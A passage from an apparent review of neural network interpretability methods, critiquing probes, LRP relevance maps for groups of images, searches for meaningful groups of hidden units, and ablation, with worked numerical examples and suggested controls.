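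A probe can also rely on parts of a layer that the network hardly uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features that a truth probe weighted most with those that most affected a language model's true-or-false answers. Only about 12 percent were the same. Removing shared features changed up to 27 percent of the answers, while removing a set of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6 percent. Similarly, unit 66 is a perfect sign of a zero in the tree, but the network may hardly use that unit.

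These findings apply to MLPs only with qualifications. In a transformer, information can stay in one patch or pass through layers unused, because later layers have other sources. A plain MLP has no connections that skip a layer, so everything that affects the output must pass through every hidden layer. If the network classifies a digit correctly, its last hidden layer must hold the information it used. It is still unclear which units hold that information, and whether it lies in their on/off states or their strengths. Probes cannot settle the second question in the deep layers, because Davel and colleagues found that states and strengths predict the class equally well there.

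Huang and Chang point out that interventions have limits too, because patching can show that part of the network affects the answer without showing what information it carries. They recommend using both methods. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to change the information a probe has found and check whether later computations change as expected. They also propose treating the choice between single units and groups as a hypothesis to test at both levels.

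### Changing the states and the strengths separately

Göring and colleagues tested on/off states by splitting each unit's output into a size and a sign, which for a ReLU unit corresponds to on or off. When they reversed the signs of a random 20 percent of the units in every layer and kept the sizes, accuracy fell to about chance.

Göring and colleagues then kept the signs and replaced every size with a random number. ResNets, convolutional networks with connections that skip layers, still classified 93 to 95 percent of the images correctly. Plain networks with ReLU units lost about 36 percentage points of accuracy but stayed far above chance. They conclude that classification depends much more on the signs than on the sizes.

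Reversing the sign of a ReLU unit's output changes only active units, because a unit that is off outputs zero. The active units then have negative outputs, which a ReLU unit never produces. Some of the collapse may come from these impossible values, so the comparison is less even than it appears.

In the test with random sizes, Göring and colleagues also restored the correct signs at every later layer. They took those signs from an undisturbed run, in which the network needed the strengths to determine which units to switch on. They acknowledge that the test does not show whether the network could have produced the correct signs by itself. Plain networks with ReLU units, which are the most like those in the sample set studies, were among those that lost the most accuracy without the original strengths.

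## Relevance maps for groups of inputs

Changing the signs and sizes of hidden outputs shows how much a network depends on them, but not which parts of an image they respond to. A relevance map can address this by scoring each pixel. Venter combined these maps with pattern sample sets so that a single map could represent many images.

### How LRP divides a score among the inputs

LRP, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with the network's score for a class and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed to its weighted sum. If aⱼ is the output of unit j and wⱼₖ is the weight from unit j to unit k, the contribution of j to k is zⱼₖ = aⱼ · wⱼₖ. The basic rule is then

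Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ) · Rₖ

where R is relevance, the inner sum covers every unit i that feeds k, and the outer sum covers every unit k that j feeds. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

Suppose a network has the inputs x = 2 and y = 1. Unit 1 has weights 1 and 2, so it outputs 2 + 2 = 4. Unit 2 has weights 3 and −4, so it outputs 6 − 4 = 2. The class score is twice the output of unit 1 minus the output of unit 2, or 8 − 2 = 6.

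| | Output | Relevance | Share passed to x | Share passed to y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Unit 2 | 2 | −2 | −6 | 4 |
| Total | | 6 | −2 | 8 |

x contributed 6 to unit 2's weighted sum of 2, so it receives 6/2 = 3 times the unit's relevance of −2. Overall, y counts strongly for the class and x counts slightly against it.

We get the same result by writing the score as −x + 8y and multiplying each weight by its input. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, note that the basic rule equals the gradient times the input in networks with only linear layers, ReLU and max-pooling. An input of zero therefore receives no relevance, whatever its weights. This would exclude the black background of an MNIST image, so Venter rescaled the pixels to run from −1 to 1. The absence of ink can then count as evidence too.

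Venter used the basic rule at the output. For most hidden layers, Venter used a nearly identical rule that adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. For the lowest layers, Venter used the αβ rule, which divides relevance separately among positive and negative contributions and gives the positive ones more weight (α = 2, β = 1).

LRP can also start from a hidden unit, using the unit's output as the relevance to divide. In the example, the map is (2, 2) for unit 1 and (6, −4) for unit 2.

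### One map for five images

Venter calls a map for a group of images a "set interpretation" and makes it in three steps:

1. Choose a layer and a group of more than 100 images of one class that share an activation pattern there.
2. Draw five of these images at random and average them pixel by pixel.
3. Pass the average image through the network and compute its relevance map.

For each of four groups of zeros in layer 7, Venter made four maps of the group's average image. One map started from the output for zero. The other three averaged the maps of individual hidden units, using all the units active in the group's pattern, only the core units, or only the variation units.

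Venter compared the maps by cosine similarity, which treats each map as a list of numbers. The similarity is 1 if the two lists are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exact opposites.

| Starting points compared | Group of 103 | Group of 199 | Group of 233 | Group of 637 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output and core units | 0.988 | 0.992 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Output and all active units | 0.599 | 0.902 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
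| Output and variation units | 0.171 | −0.163 | 0.527 | 0.430 |
| All active units and core units | 0.563 | 0.903 | 0.977 | 0.996 |
| All active units and variation units | 0.888 | 0.262 | 0.665 | 0.490 |
| Core units and variation units | 0.121 | −0.178 | 0.492 | 0.412 |

The core maps are very similar to the output maps in all four groups, but the variation maps are not. Venter takes this to confirm that core units represent what a class has in common and that variation units represent what sets its groups apart.

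In the group of 103, however, the map of all active units is closer to the variation map than to the core map, even though the pattern has 34 core units and only three variation units. LRP is linear in the relevance it starts from, so the map of all active units is a weighted mix of the other two. The three similarities imply that the variation units contribute about 1.8 times as much to it as the core units. The average map for a single variation unit must then be about 20 times as large as the average map for a single core unit.

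A unit with a small output can still have a large map, because its positive and negative scores can largely cancel in the sum. This happens in the two-unit example, where unit 2 outputs half as much as unit 1 but has larger scores. Averaging the maps of hidden units also ignores their outgoing weights. The average for the two units is (4, −1), whereas the output map is (−2, 8), so the signs are reversed for both inputs. A map that starts from hidden units shows what drives those units, which can differ from what drives the class score.

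### Recovering digits from merged classes

Venter also tested whether the groups reflect real differences within a class. He trained a network of the same shape as the main one on MNIST with the digits merged into five classes: 0 and 1, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 6 and 7, and 8 and 9. It classified 97.96 percent of test images correctly. In the last hidden layer, the average images of the large groups in the first class clearly showed either a zero or a one, and their relevance maps also differed. The groups generally separated twos from threes too, but the maps for these two digits were very similar, which Venter attributes to the many features the digits share.

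Results were weaker for the synthetic curves. Venter merged sine with secant, cosine with cotangent, and tangent with cosecant. The network classified every image correctly, but the groups in its second-to-last hidden layer only partly separated the original curves. The maps highlighted seemingly random parts of the background. Venter suggests that this network may have been too small to produce clear maps.

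Before the merger, the maps for sine curves correctly highlighted the empty corners. After the merger, the network no longer has to distinguish sine from secant, so it can use any pixels that separate these two curves from the other four. A map of those pixels could be accurate even if it looks random.

A deletion test could help to decide this. Venter ran one on the original networks and found that masking the highest-scoring 14 percent of pixels lowered the class score, but does not report a comparison with randomly chosen pixels. Venter also set the masked pixels to 0, which is mid-grey, so some of the fall may be due to the unusual images this created. Running the test on the merged networks, with random pixels as a control, would show whether the apparently random background affects the score.

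The evidence that the groups separate the digits also needs to be quantitative. Venter judged each group by the average of five images. If a tenth of a group's images showed the other digit, a random sample of five would include none of them 59 percent of the time. The original labels are available, so one could count the images of each digit in every group.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler made such a count in their cat-and-dog experiment, where the average purity of the groups fell from 96 to 54 percent when the patch colours were random. For the merged digits, one would also need the purity of similar groups formed from raw pixels or by an untrained network, because zeros and ones look so different that those groups might separate them too.

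### A baseline for similar maps

We can only judge a cosine similarity of 0.98 if we know how similar two maps would be without the relationship in question. In the dissertation, for example, Venter checked the LRP program against Captum, a widely used library of explanation tools. With the αβ rule alone and pixels between −1 and 1, the two programs' maps had what Venter calls large visual differences. Captum appeared to separate positive from negative weights, when the rule requires separating positive from negative contributions. Yet the maps' average cosine similarity was 0.953 to 0.968, depending on the digit.

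Venter suspects that the shared background raised these figures. Suppose two maps have the same score at 745 of an image's 784 pixels, while their scores at the other 39 are of the same size but unrelated. Their cosine similarity is then 0.95, even if those 39 pixels are of most interest.

The Captum comparison shows that maps can differ clearly even when their similarity is above 0.95. It is not a direct baseline for the core maps, because it used a different combination of rules and did not start from hidden units. The background also does not make all maps similar, since the output and variation maps had similarities as low as −0.16.

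More recent work measures this problem with a test that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018, which replaces a network's trained weights with random ones. If a map hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the network learned. Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, applied the test to small classifiers of medical images, which score square patches of each image. The maps before and after had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but the rank correlation between their patch scores was negative, and their highest-scoring tenths of patches overlapped by only 0.109, where chance would give 0.10. Angelakis concludes that cosine similarity alone is unreliable for smooth maps without negative scores. Venter's maps contain negative scores, so they may behave differently, but the rank correlation and overlap would be easy to calculate for them too.

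The right baseline depends on the method. In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), randomising all the weights reduced the cosine similarity to 0.357 across 100 photographs. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), a variant of LRP produced almost the same maps even with random weights in the last three layers, with similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00 on two other measures. So a similarity of 0.98 would be meaningful for the first method but not for the second.

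Sixt and colleagues explain why some forms of LRP are so insensitive. If a rule passes on only positive contributions, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Multiplying by many such matrices turns almost any starting relevance towards the same direction, so later layers can change little except the overall size of the map. The αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 allows negative entries, but in their experiments on large image classifiers, maps that started from different random values still converged to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The basic rule did not have this problem.

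*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) offers a related explanation by proving that scores under the αβ rule have bounds that do not depend on the size of the network's weights.

Venter applied the αβ rule only in the lowest layers, and the core and variation maps remained different, so the maps did not fully converge. Partial convergence could still have made the core and output maps more alike. Two controls would measure this:

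- Start from random relevance values in layer 7 and compare the resulting map with the output map.
- Use an average image of zeros, but start from the output for another digit, such as three.

If either map also has a similarity of about 0.98 to the output map for zero, the high figures for core units are not evidence that those units represent the class.

Venter describes the randomisation test when reviewing earlier work but does not report applying it to the group maps. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, the test works for any type of explanation that has a suitable measure of similarity. However, *Playing the network backward* (2026) warns that similarity can stay deceptively high because structure from the input survives the randomisation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that a method can pass the test and still be uninformative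 in practice.

### The average of five images

The average of five handwritten zeros is a blurred image that may not resemble any real digit. It may also activate different units in layer 7 than the zeros do, even if all five zeros have the same activation pattern there, because inputs that share only the pattern of one deep layer need not form a convex region.

This would affect the variation maps most. If a variation unit is off for the average image, its output is zero and no relevance passes back through it. Some groups have only two variation units, so losing one would leave a map based on a single unit. Venter does not report the patterns of the average images, although checking them would take only one forward pass per image.

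Averaging five maps instead of five images would avoid the problem. Venter lists this as future work, but the dissertation's summary of contributions describes the method as if it already worked this way. Under the basic rule, the two procedures give the same result when all five images lie in one linear region, because the gradient is constant there. MNIST images rarely share a region, so the results would usually differ.

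Five images are also a small sample. Venter expects larger samples to give more accurate maps but did not test this. Binder and colleagues show that when LRP maps are averaged over independently drawn inputs, the guaranteed limit on the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of inputs. They mainly apply this to altered copies of a single image, but the same rate applies to images drawn at random from a large group. Using 500 images instead of five would reduce the limit by a factor of ten. Repeating the existing method with new random draws of five images would show how much the similarities in the table vary by chance.

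Venter also states that group maps are highly similar to the maps of individual images. The table cannot support this claim, because it compares different maps of the same average image. A direct test would compare each image's map with the map of its group and with the maps of other groups of the same digit. If a zero's map is equally similar to all of them, the pattern has not grouped the images by their explanations.

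*A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) instead groups inputs by their explanations. SHAP gives each feature a share of the credit for a prediction, so each input has a list of shares. The study clustered these lists with HDBSCAN and averaged them within each cluster. In simulated data where one class was built from two subgroups, the clusters recovered both. The averages also showed that two clusters had received similar predictions for different reasons.

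In that method, the explanations within a cluster are similar by construction. Pattern sample sets do not guarantee this similarity, so finding that relevance maps are more similar within sets than between them would be evidence that the patterns reflect how the network treats its inputs.

### Many core units and few variation units

The core maps in the table average 34 units each, and the variation maps average between two and five. This difference in numbers could produce much of the contrast between the two kinds of map. Suppose 37 active units have equally large but completely unrelated maps, and the output map is their sum. The average of any 34 of these maps then has a cosine similarity of √(34/37) = 0.96 to the output map, while the average of any three has only √(3/37) = 0.28, even though all the units are equally important.

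This simple model implies that the map of all active units should match the output map exactly, but in the group of 103 the similarity was only 0.599. Leaving out the three variation units raised it to 0.988. A random selection of 34 of the 37 units would leave out exactly those three with a probability of only 1 in 7,770, so the choice of core units may have mattered in this group. In the group of 637, the map of all active units already had a similarity of 0.992 to the output map, and restricting it to core units raised this only to 0.993.

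Venter did not compare the core units with random subsets of the same size. Drawing many random sets of 34 active units would show whether the core maps are unusually close to the output maps. The corresponding control for the variation units is sets of two to five core units. If these small sets also have similarities between about −0.2 and 0.5, the low figures for variation units are due to there being so few of them. If the small sets reach 0.9, the variation units respond to something different.

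Even with these controls, cosine similarity would not show how much of the class score depends on core units, because it ignores the size of both maps. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to calculate this share. It assigns relevance to every chain of units from an input to the output, scaled so that the relevances of all chains sum to 1. The relevance of any set of units in a layer is the total relevance of the chains that pass through it.

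In the two-unit example, unit 1's share is 8/6 = 1.33 and unit 2's is −2/6 = −0.33. The same approach divides the output map into a part that passes through unit 1, (4, 4), and a part that passes through unit 2, (−6, 4). These parts add up to the output map, (−2, 8), so they now include the outgoing weights.

Xiong and colleagues applied their measure to VGG16, a large image classifier, and identified groups of channels in several layers that together focus on characteristic features of a class. In Venter's network, the measure would divide each output map exactly into the parts that pass through core units, variation units and any other units the average image activates. It would also show whether the three variation units in the group of 103, which have large maps, contribute much to the score for zero.

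## Searching for small groups of units that carry meaning

Small groups of units fall between a single unit and the pattern of a whole layer. For example, three or four units might all be on at once only when an image shows a skyscraper. Such a group could be more specific than one unit and easier to understand than a hundred.

Searching for meaningful groups of units is difficult because there are so many possible groups. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* that a layer of only 64 units has about 2⁶⁴ of them, or 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A computer that tested a billion groups per second would need about 585 years to test them all. Small groups are manageable, since there are only 2,016 pairs, 41,664 triples and 635,376 groups of four. But a method that links groups in two such layers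 has 2¹²⁸ combinations to consider, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Every method therefore needs a score for ranking groups and a shortcut that avoids testing most of them.

### Rules between layers

In *What's in the Box?*, Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken (2021) look for rules of the form X → Y, where X and Y are sets of units in neighbouring layers. A rule means that the units in Y are usually on when those in X are. The search starts at the output, where X is a set of classes and Y is a set of units in the last hidden layer. Each Y then becomes the X for the layer before it, so a chain of rules leads from a class back through the network.

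A rule's score is the number of bits it saves in recording which units are on for which inputs. Instead of listing the inputs for each unit separately, one can state where the rule holds and list only the remaining cases. A rule is worth keeping if it saves more bits than it takes to write down.

The supplement, *Exploring the Inner Life of Neural Networks with Robust Rules*, works through an example with 100 inputs. Unit A is on for 40 of them, B for 35, C for 33 and D for 35. B and C are both on for 30 of the 40 inputs that turn on A. If the three were unrelated, the number would be about five. Describing the table without rules takes 375.92 bits. The rule A → {B, C} takes about 13 bits to write down but shortens the description of B and C from 178 bits to 73, and the total falls to 284.44 bits.

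Fischer and colleagues' program, ExplaiNN, builds rules step by step. For each unit in the earlier layer, it lists the units or classes in the later layer that most reliably accompany it, and tries groups from the top of this list as X. It then merges rules with similar X into rules with a larger Y whenever this saves bits. A rule can hold when only some of its members are on, which makes it robust to noise and allows X to mean "any of these classes". Rules about classes need this because an image has only one class. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the search took up to six hours. It returned between a few hundred and 3,000 rules across the networks they studied.

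One rule links seven dog breeds, including the pug and the Pekinese, to five units in the last hidden layer of VGG-S, an ImageNet classifier. To interpret a rule, Fischer and colleagues generate a synthetic image that strongly activates all its units. For these five units, the image shows the breeds' characteristic face, while images for the individual units reveal little. Other rules divide a class, such as Great Danes, for which three separate groups of units each respond to a different colour and pattern of fur. Venter hoped to find this kind of difference within a class with variation units.

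*Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) measured how accurately rules of varying complexity describe hidden units and found large differences between layers.

### Activation rules in graph networks

Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues (2024), in *On GNN explanability with activation rules*, search for groups of units in graph neural networks, whose input is a graph, such as a molecule with atoms as vertices and bonds as edges. Their networks have three layers of 20 units, and every unit produces one output per vertex, based on that vertex and its surroundings. A rule links a group of units in one layer to one of two classes. A graph satisfies the rule if at least one of its vertices turns on every unit in the group.

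The score is higher for groups whose units are unlikely to be on together by chance. Each graph that satisfies the rule contributes the sum of −log₂ P over the units in the group, where P is the expected probability that the unit is on at the qualifying vertex. If several vertices qualify, the highest sum counts. The score for a class is the total over all graphs divided by 1 + 0.6 × (number of units). The final score is this class score minus the other class's, with both weighted for class size.

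Suppose two graphs of the first class satisfy a rule with two units. The probabilities are 0.72 and 0.34 in one graph, and 0.99 and 0.47 in the other. The information is 0.47 + 1.56 + 0.01 + 1.09 = 3.13 bits, and the score is 3.13/2.2 = 1.42. No graph of the other class satisfies the rule, so there is nothing to subtract. The unit with a probability of 0.99 adds only 0.01 bits because it was nearly certain to be on.

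After the program chooses the best rule, it sets the probabilities that the rule accounts for to 1, so those activations don't add to the score of any other rule. The search covers about a million groups per layer, but it skips all extensions of a group when an upper bound shows that none can beat the best rule found so far. The search took between three minutes and two and a half days.

To interpret a rule, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues compare the vertices that satisfy it with those that don't. In one synthetic data set, every graph contained either a ring of five vertices or a "house", a square with a triangle on top. A rule with six units held in 474 graphs that the network classified as containing a house and in 16 others. The vertices that satisfied it were the bottom corners of the house. They belonged to no triangle, but one of their two neighbours did. In a set of 4,337 molecules,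 some of which cause mutations, several rules picked out fragments that chemists already knew to be toxic, such as parts of aromatic amines.

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues also trained a decision tree on the number of vertices in each graph that satisfied each rule. On test graphs, it matched the network's output in 86 to 98 percent of cases. They extracted up to 60 rules per network, and each network has 60 hidden units. They do not report a tree trained on the same counts for the 60 single units, which would have shown whether the groups add anything.

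### One filter or a weighted combination

One can also start with a concept and look for the units that detect it, instead of finding a group first and then working out what it means. Fong and Vedaldi do this for convolutional filters in *Net2Vec* (2018). A filter is a unit that applies the same weights at every position in an image, so its output is a map. They mainly studied AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers, using more than 60,000 images labelled with 1,197 concepts, such as dogs, wheels and colours. For 682 of these concepts, the labels also outline the relevant pixels.

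To test a single filter, Fong and Vedaldi marked the positions where its output was in its top 0.5 percent and compared the marked area with the outline using the Jaccard index. To test a combination, they gave each filter in the layer a learned weight, added up the weights of the filters that passed this threshold at a position, and marked the position if the sum was positive. In a separate task, they used the average output of each filter to predict whether a concept appeared anywhere in the image. They chose the best filter and learned the weights on training images, then scored both on validation images.

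The table shows the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single filter.

| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining the concept | 91.6 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 75.7 |
| Detecting whether it is present | 87.8 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 87.9 | 88.1 |

The fifth layer has 256 filters, which can form about 10²⁵ groups of 16. Fong and Vedaldi avoided searching through these groups by learning weights for all the filters, keeping the filters with the largest weights, and training again with only those. Outlining worked best with 8 filters for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. Detection of most kinds of concept stopped improving at about 50 filters. Later work, such as *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023), uses the version with 16 filters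 as a baseline.

A concept usually involves several filters, but often only a small part of the layer. Single filters are still informative about the combination. From the third layer on, a filter's overlap with a concept was significantly correlated with its weight in the combination for about 80 percent of concepts, counting negative weights as zero. The same filter can also serve several concepts, such as one in the fifth layer that responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

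### Labels for single units and for groups

Net2Vec can only find concepts that someone has labelled in advance. Concept induction draws on a much larger vocabulary. Dalal and colleagues trained a network to recognise ten kinds of scene and labelled the 64 units of its last hidden layer in three steps:

1. For each unit, they collected the images that produced at least 80 percent of its maximum output, and those that produced at most 20 percent.
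2. A reasoning program searched about two million categories derived from Wikipedia for a description that fits the objects in the high-output images but not those in the low-output images.
3. They searched Google Images for that description and checked how many of the results turned the unit on. They confirmed the label if at least 80 percent did.

The last step matters because a label can happen to fit the images that activate a unit most strongly. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a unit in an image classifier whose strongest images suggested two labels. When the labels were tested, "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 0.98, while the label for small round beards had only 0.26.

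Dalal and colleagues confirmed 20 labels, but many of the units with those labels were also on for other images. The "cross walk" unit was on for 88.7 percent of crosswalk images and 28.9 percent of the rest. For "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a motorway, the figures were 95.5 and 85.0 percent. The paper describes these as counts of outputs above 80 percent of the maximum, but in a further test the average output for crosswalk images was less than 40 percent of the maximum. A follow-up paper gives nearly the same figures for outputs above zero, the threshold that defines a sample set.

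False matches still appear in newer studies of single units. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) confirmed labels for 32 of 64 units, using a different network and image collection. Its "snowy mountain" unit was on for 95 percent of matching images and 53 percent of the others. In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026), a "bathtub" unit was on for every image of a bathtub and for 52 percent of the others.

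In a follow-up paper, *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) tested whether groups of units do better than single units. They combined only units with related labels, which avoided testing all 2⁶⁴ groups. They took the three best labels for each unit, found the units that shared a concept, and tested all combinations of those units. The table shows some of the results for "skyscraper".

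| Units that must all be on | Skyscraper images | Other images | Other images, outputs above 20% of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% | 21.9% |
| 22, 63 | 96.9% | 36.4% | 5.5% |
| 22, 54, 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% |
| 22, 26, 54, 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% | 0.9% |

If one image in ten shows a skyscraper, an image that turns on unit 22 has a 17 percent chance of showing one. For an image that turns on all four units, the chance is 41 percent. The group is more informative than unit 22 alone, but almost a fifth of skyscraper images don't turn on all four units.

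Some of this improvement is automatic, because requiring another unit to be on can only reduce the number of matches, whether true or false. A group is therefore useful only if it loses far fewer true matches than false ones. The first three units meet this condition, but they respond to many of the same images without skyscrapers. All three turn on for 29 percent of those images, compared with about 20 percent if their responses to them were unrelated.

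Raising the threshold for a single unit is a simpler alternative. Counting only outputs above 20 percent of the maximum reduces unit 22's false matches to 21.9 percent, fewer than the three units produce at a threshold of zero. Dalal and colleagues give the share of true matches only for outputs above zero, so it is unclear which method would miss fewer skyscrapers.

### Groups that influence another unit

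In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) define a group by its effect on a unit in the next layer. They cut the images of one class into patches of different sizes and find those that most strongly activate the target unit. They then look for the small set of units in the preceding layer whose removal would change this list of patches the most. They call these units "core concept neurons", which are unrelated to Venter's core units.

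Testing every set would again take too long, so NeurFlow gives each preceding unit an importance score that estimates its contribution to the target's output. It computes the score from gradients measured at several steps as the unit's own output rises from zero, then keeps the units with the highest absolute scores. Cao and colleagues found that a unit's score correlated strongly with how much the target's patches changed after they removed the unit.

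A single unit may respond to several unrelated things, so NeurFlow next divides each unit's patches into clusters of similar ones. It chooses the number of clusters using the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. This score is defined only for two or more clusters, so it cannot by itself show that a unit has just one meaning. NeurFlow puts two units in the same group if they have similar clusters. It builds a tree of these groups, working backwards from the output for a class, with weights for the groups' influence on each other.

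NeurFlow, ExplaiNN, Net2Vec and the skyscraper groups rely on units that look relevant individually or whose contributions add up. They could miss units that are informative only in combination, such as the two units in the eight-input example, where each unit is on for half of the inputs in each class. The search in graph networks could find that pair because it evaluates groups directly. Its rules would still describe only the inputs that turn on both units, because they cannot require a unit to be off.

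### Groups that fit by chance

The larger the search, the more likely some group fits a concept by accident. Suppose 64 units each switch on at random for half of all images, and we have ten images, five of which show a beard. The expected number of single units that are on for exactly the five bearded images is 64/1,024, or 0.06. If we also count groups of two to four units that are all on at the same time for exactly these images, the expected number of perfect fits rises to 1.6. Testing on new images would quickly show that none of these fits has anything to do with beards.

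Fong and Vedaldi saw a similar effect. In the fifth layer, the weighted combination of filters did worse on validation images than the best single filter at detecting 133 concepts. Of these, 103 had at most 20 positive training images, and all but one had fewer than 100. The weights had fitted accidental features of a few training images.

The studies differ in how well they guard against chance fits:

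| Study | Data beyond those used in the search | Significance test | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | Synthetic data with planted rules | None | Random weights into the same class |
| Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues | Test graphs for the decision tree | None | None |
| Fong and Vedaldi | Validation images | None for the comparison with single filters | None |
| Dalal and colleagues, 2023 | New web images | 19 of 20 labels passed | None |
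| Dalal and colleagues, 2024 | Newly annotated images | 72 of 132 tests passed | None |

ExplaiNN recovered most of the planted rules without adding redundant ones, even when there was almost as much noise as signal. Its score also makes accidental rules less likely, because naming more units takes more bits. But the score compares each rule with a baseline that treats the units as unrelated, and units in a trained network are already related because they respond to the same classes. A rule can therefore save many bits because its units tend to be on together, even if the group has no meaning of its own.

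To test whether the rules matter for classification, Fischer and colleagues set the weights from a rule's units to the corresponding class to zero. Accuracy for that class fell much further, usually to zero, than when they zeroed an equal number of random weights. This shows that the choice of units matters, but not that they matter as a group, because the units in a rule are often on for the class and probably have large weights individually. A stricter control would zero the weights from the units that are individually most often on for the class.

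The synthetic images need a control too. Fong and Vedaldi cite a 2013 study by Christian Szegedy and colleagues in which the images that most activated random combinations of a layer's units also looked coherent. The synthetic image for the five dog units is clearer than the images for the individual units, but it should be compared with images for random groups of five.

The search had an advantage in a further test on the graph networks. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues removed the part of each graph that a rule highlighted and checked whether the network's decision changed. When they removed ten edges from each molecule in the mutation data, 60 percent of the decisions changed, compared with 40 percent for the best competing method. But for each explanation they used the rule that scored highest on this measure, and choosing the best of many random selections of edges would also raise the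 score. When they instead kept only the highlighted part, the competing method GNNExplainer preserved the decision better on most data sets.

The concept-induction studies use significance tests to answer narrower questions. In 2023, Dalal and colleagues reserved a fifth of the web images and tested whether each unit's output was higher for images that matched its label. Nineteen of the 20 labels passed, most with p-values below 0.00001, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. "Central reservation" was among those that passed, although its unit was on for 85 percent of the other images. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) also uses separate images to find labels (70 percent) and to validate them (30 percent).

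In 2024, Dalal and colleagues ran 132 tests of whether false matches were rarer in 1,050 annotated photographs than in the web images. Of these, 72 passed, compared with about seven expected by chance if there were no difference. For the concept "building", the share of false matches for a pair of units fell from 43 percent in the web images to 11 percent in the photographs, but for "buffet", the share for a single unit rose from 33 to 40 percent. Dalal and colleagues then pooled the concepts that had passed and tested whether false matches had fallen overall. This is circular, because they had selected those concepts for such a fall.

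None of these tests compares the skyscraper group with other groups of four units. One could shuffle the concept labels among the images, repeat the entire search, and record the best group it finds. Doing this many times would show how good a group the search can find by chance.

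## What happens when units are switched off

Ablation tests whether a network's decisions depend on a unit, which the unit's sample set cannot show. The experimenter switches the unit off, or fixes its output at some value, and measures how the decisions change.

### What ablation changes

If an input already leaves a ReLU unit off, setting the unit's output to zero doesn't change the network's output, because the later layers receive the same values as before. Zeroing a unit can therefore affect the network's output only for inputs in its sample set. If a unit is on for every seven and for no other digit, zeroing it can change the network's answers only for sevens, so accuracy over ten equally common digits can fall by at most ten percentage points. The network's answers may also stay the same for some or all of the inputs in a unit's sample set.

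The main alternative to setting a unit's output to zero is to fix it at its average. If the unit above outputs 5 for every seven and 0 for everything else, its average is 0.5. Fixing it there removes most of the signal from the sevens and adds a weak false signal to every other image. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues compared the two methods in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), using networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Zeroing did significantly less damage, so they used it in their other experiments.

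Neither value is neutral in every network. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied language models that judge statements true or false. They paired each statement with one of the opposite kind and worked out how much of a unit's true-or-false signal remains when its output is fixed at v:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint of the unit's outputs for the two statements, and Δ is its output for the other statement minus its output for this one. The signal is intact at λ = 1, absent at 0 and fully reversed at −1.

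Suppose a unit outputs 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false partner. Fixing the output at 4 gives λ = 0 for both statements and removes the signal. Fixing it at 0 gives λ = −2 for the true statement, which pushes the model further towards "false" than the false statement would. For the false statement it gives λ = 2, which doubles the signal instead of removing it. A third method, resampling, replaces the unit's output with its output for another input, so λ depends on which input the experimenter draws.

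### When two units do the same job

Ablating one unit can also mislead if another unit duplicates it. Suppose three units each output 1 for every seven and 0 for every other digit. Units 1 and 2 have outgoing weights of 1, unit 3 has a weight of 0, and the network answers "seven" if the weighted sum is above 0.5. Ablating any one of the three changes no answers, even though units 1 and 2 contribute to the sum and unit 3 does not.

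| Units removed | Sum for a seven | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Seven |
| 1 | 1 | Seven |
| 2 | 1 | Seven |
| 3 | 2 | Seven |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | Seven |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | Not seven |

The three units have identical sample sets, and removing any one of them leaves accuracy unchanged. The network needs at least one of units 1 and 2 and never uses unit 3, but this shows only when units 1 and 2 are removed together.

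Measuring the sum instead of the answer would show that removing unit 1 halves the sum. But even this effect can disappear in a later layer. If that layer computes 1 − ReLU(1 − sum), its output is 1 whether the sum is 2 or 1.

Dropout switches off random units during training, which favors networks that duplicate information across units. Morcos and colleagues trained MLPs on MNIST with dropout rates of 10 to 30 percent. These networks lost little training accuracy until the share of units removed exceeded the rate used in training. Units may also duplicate information without dropout, for instance deep units with nearly identical class sample sets.

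### Selective units and overall accuracy

Researchers have argued since 2018 about whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. Morcos and colleagues measured this preference with a selectivity index:

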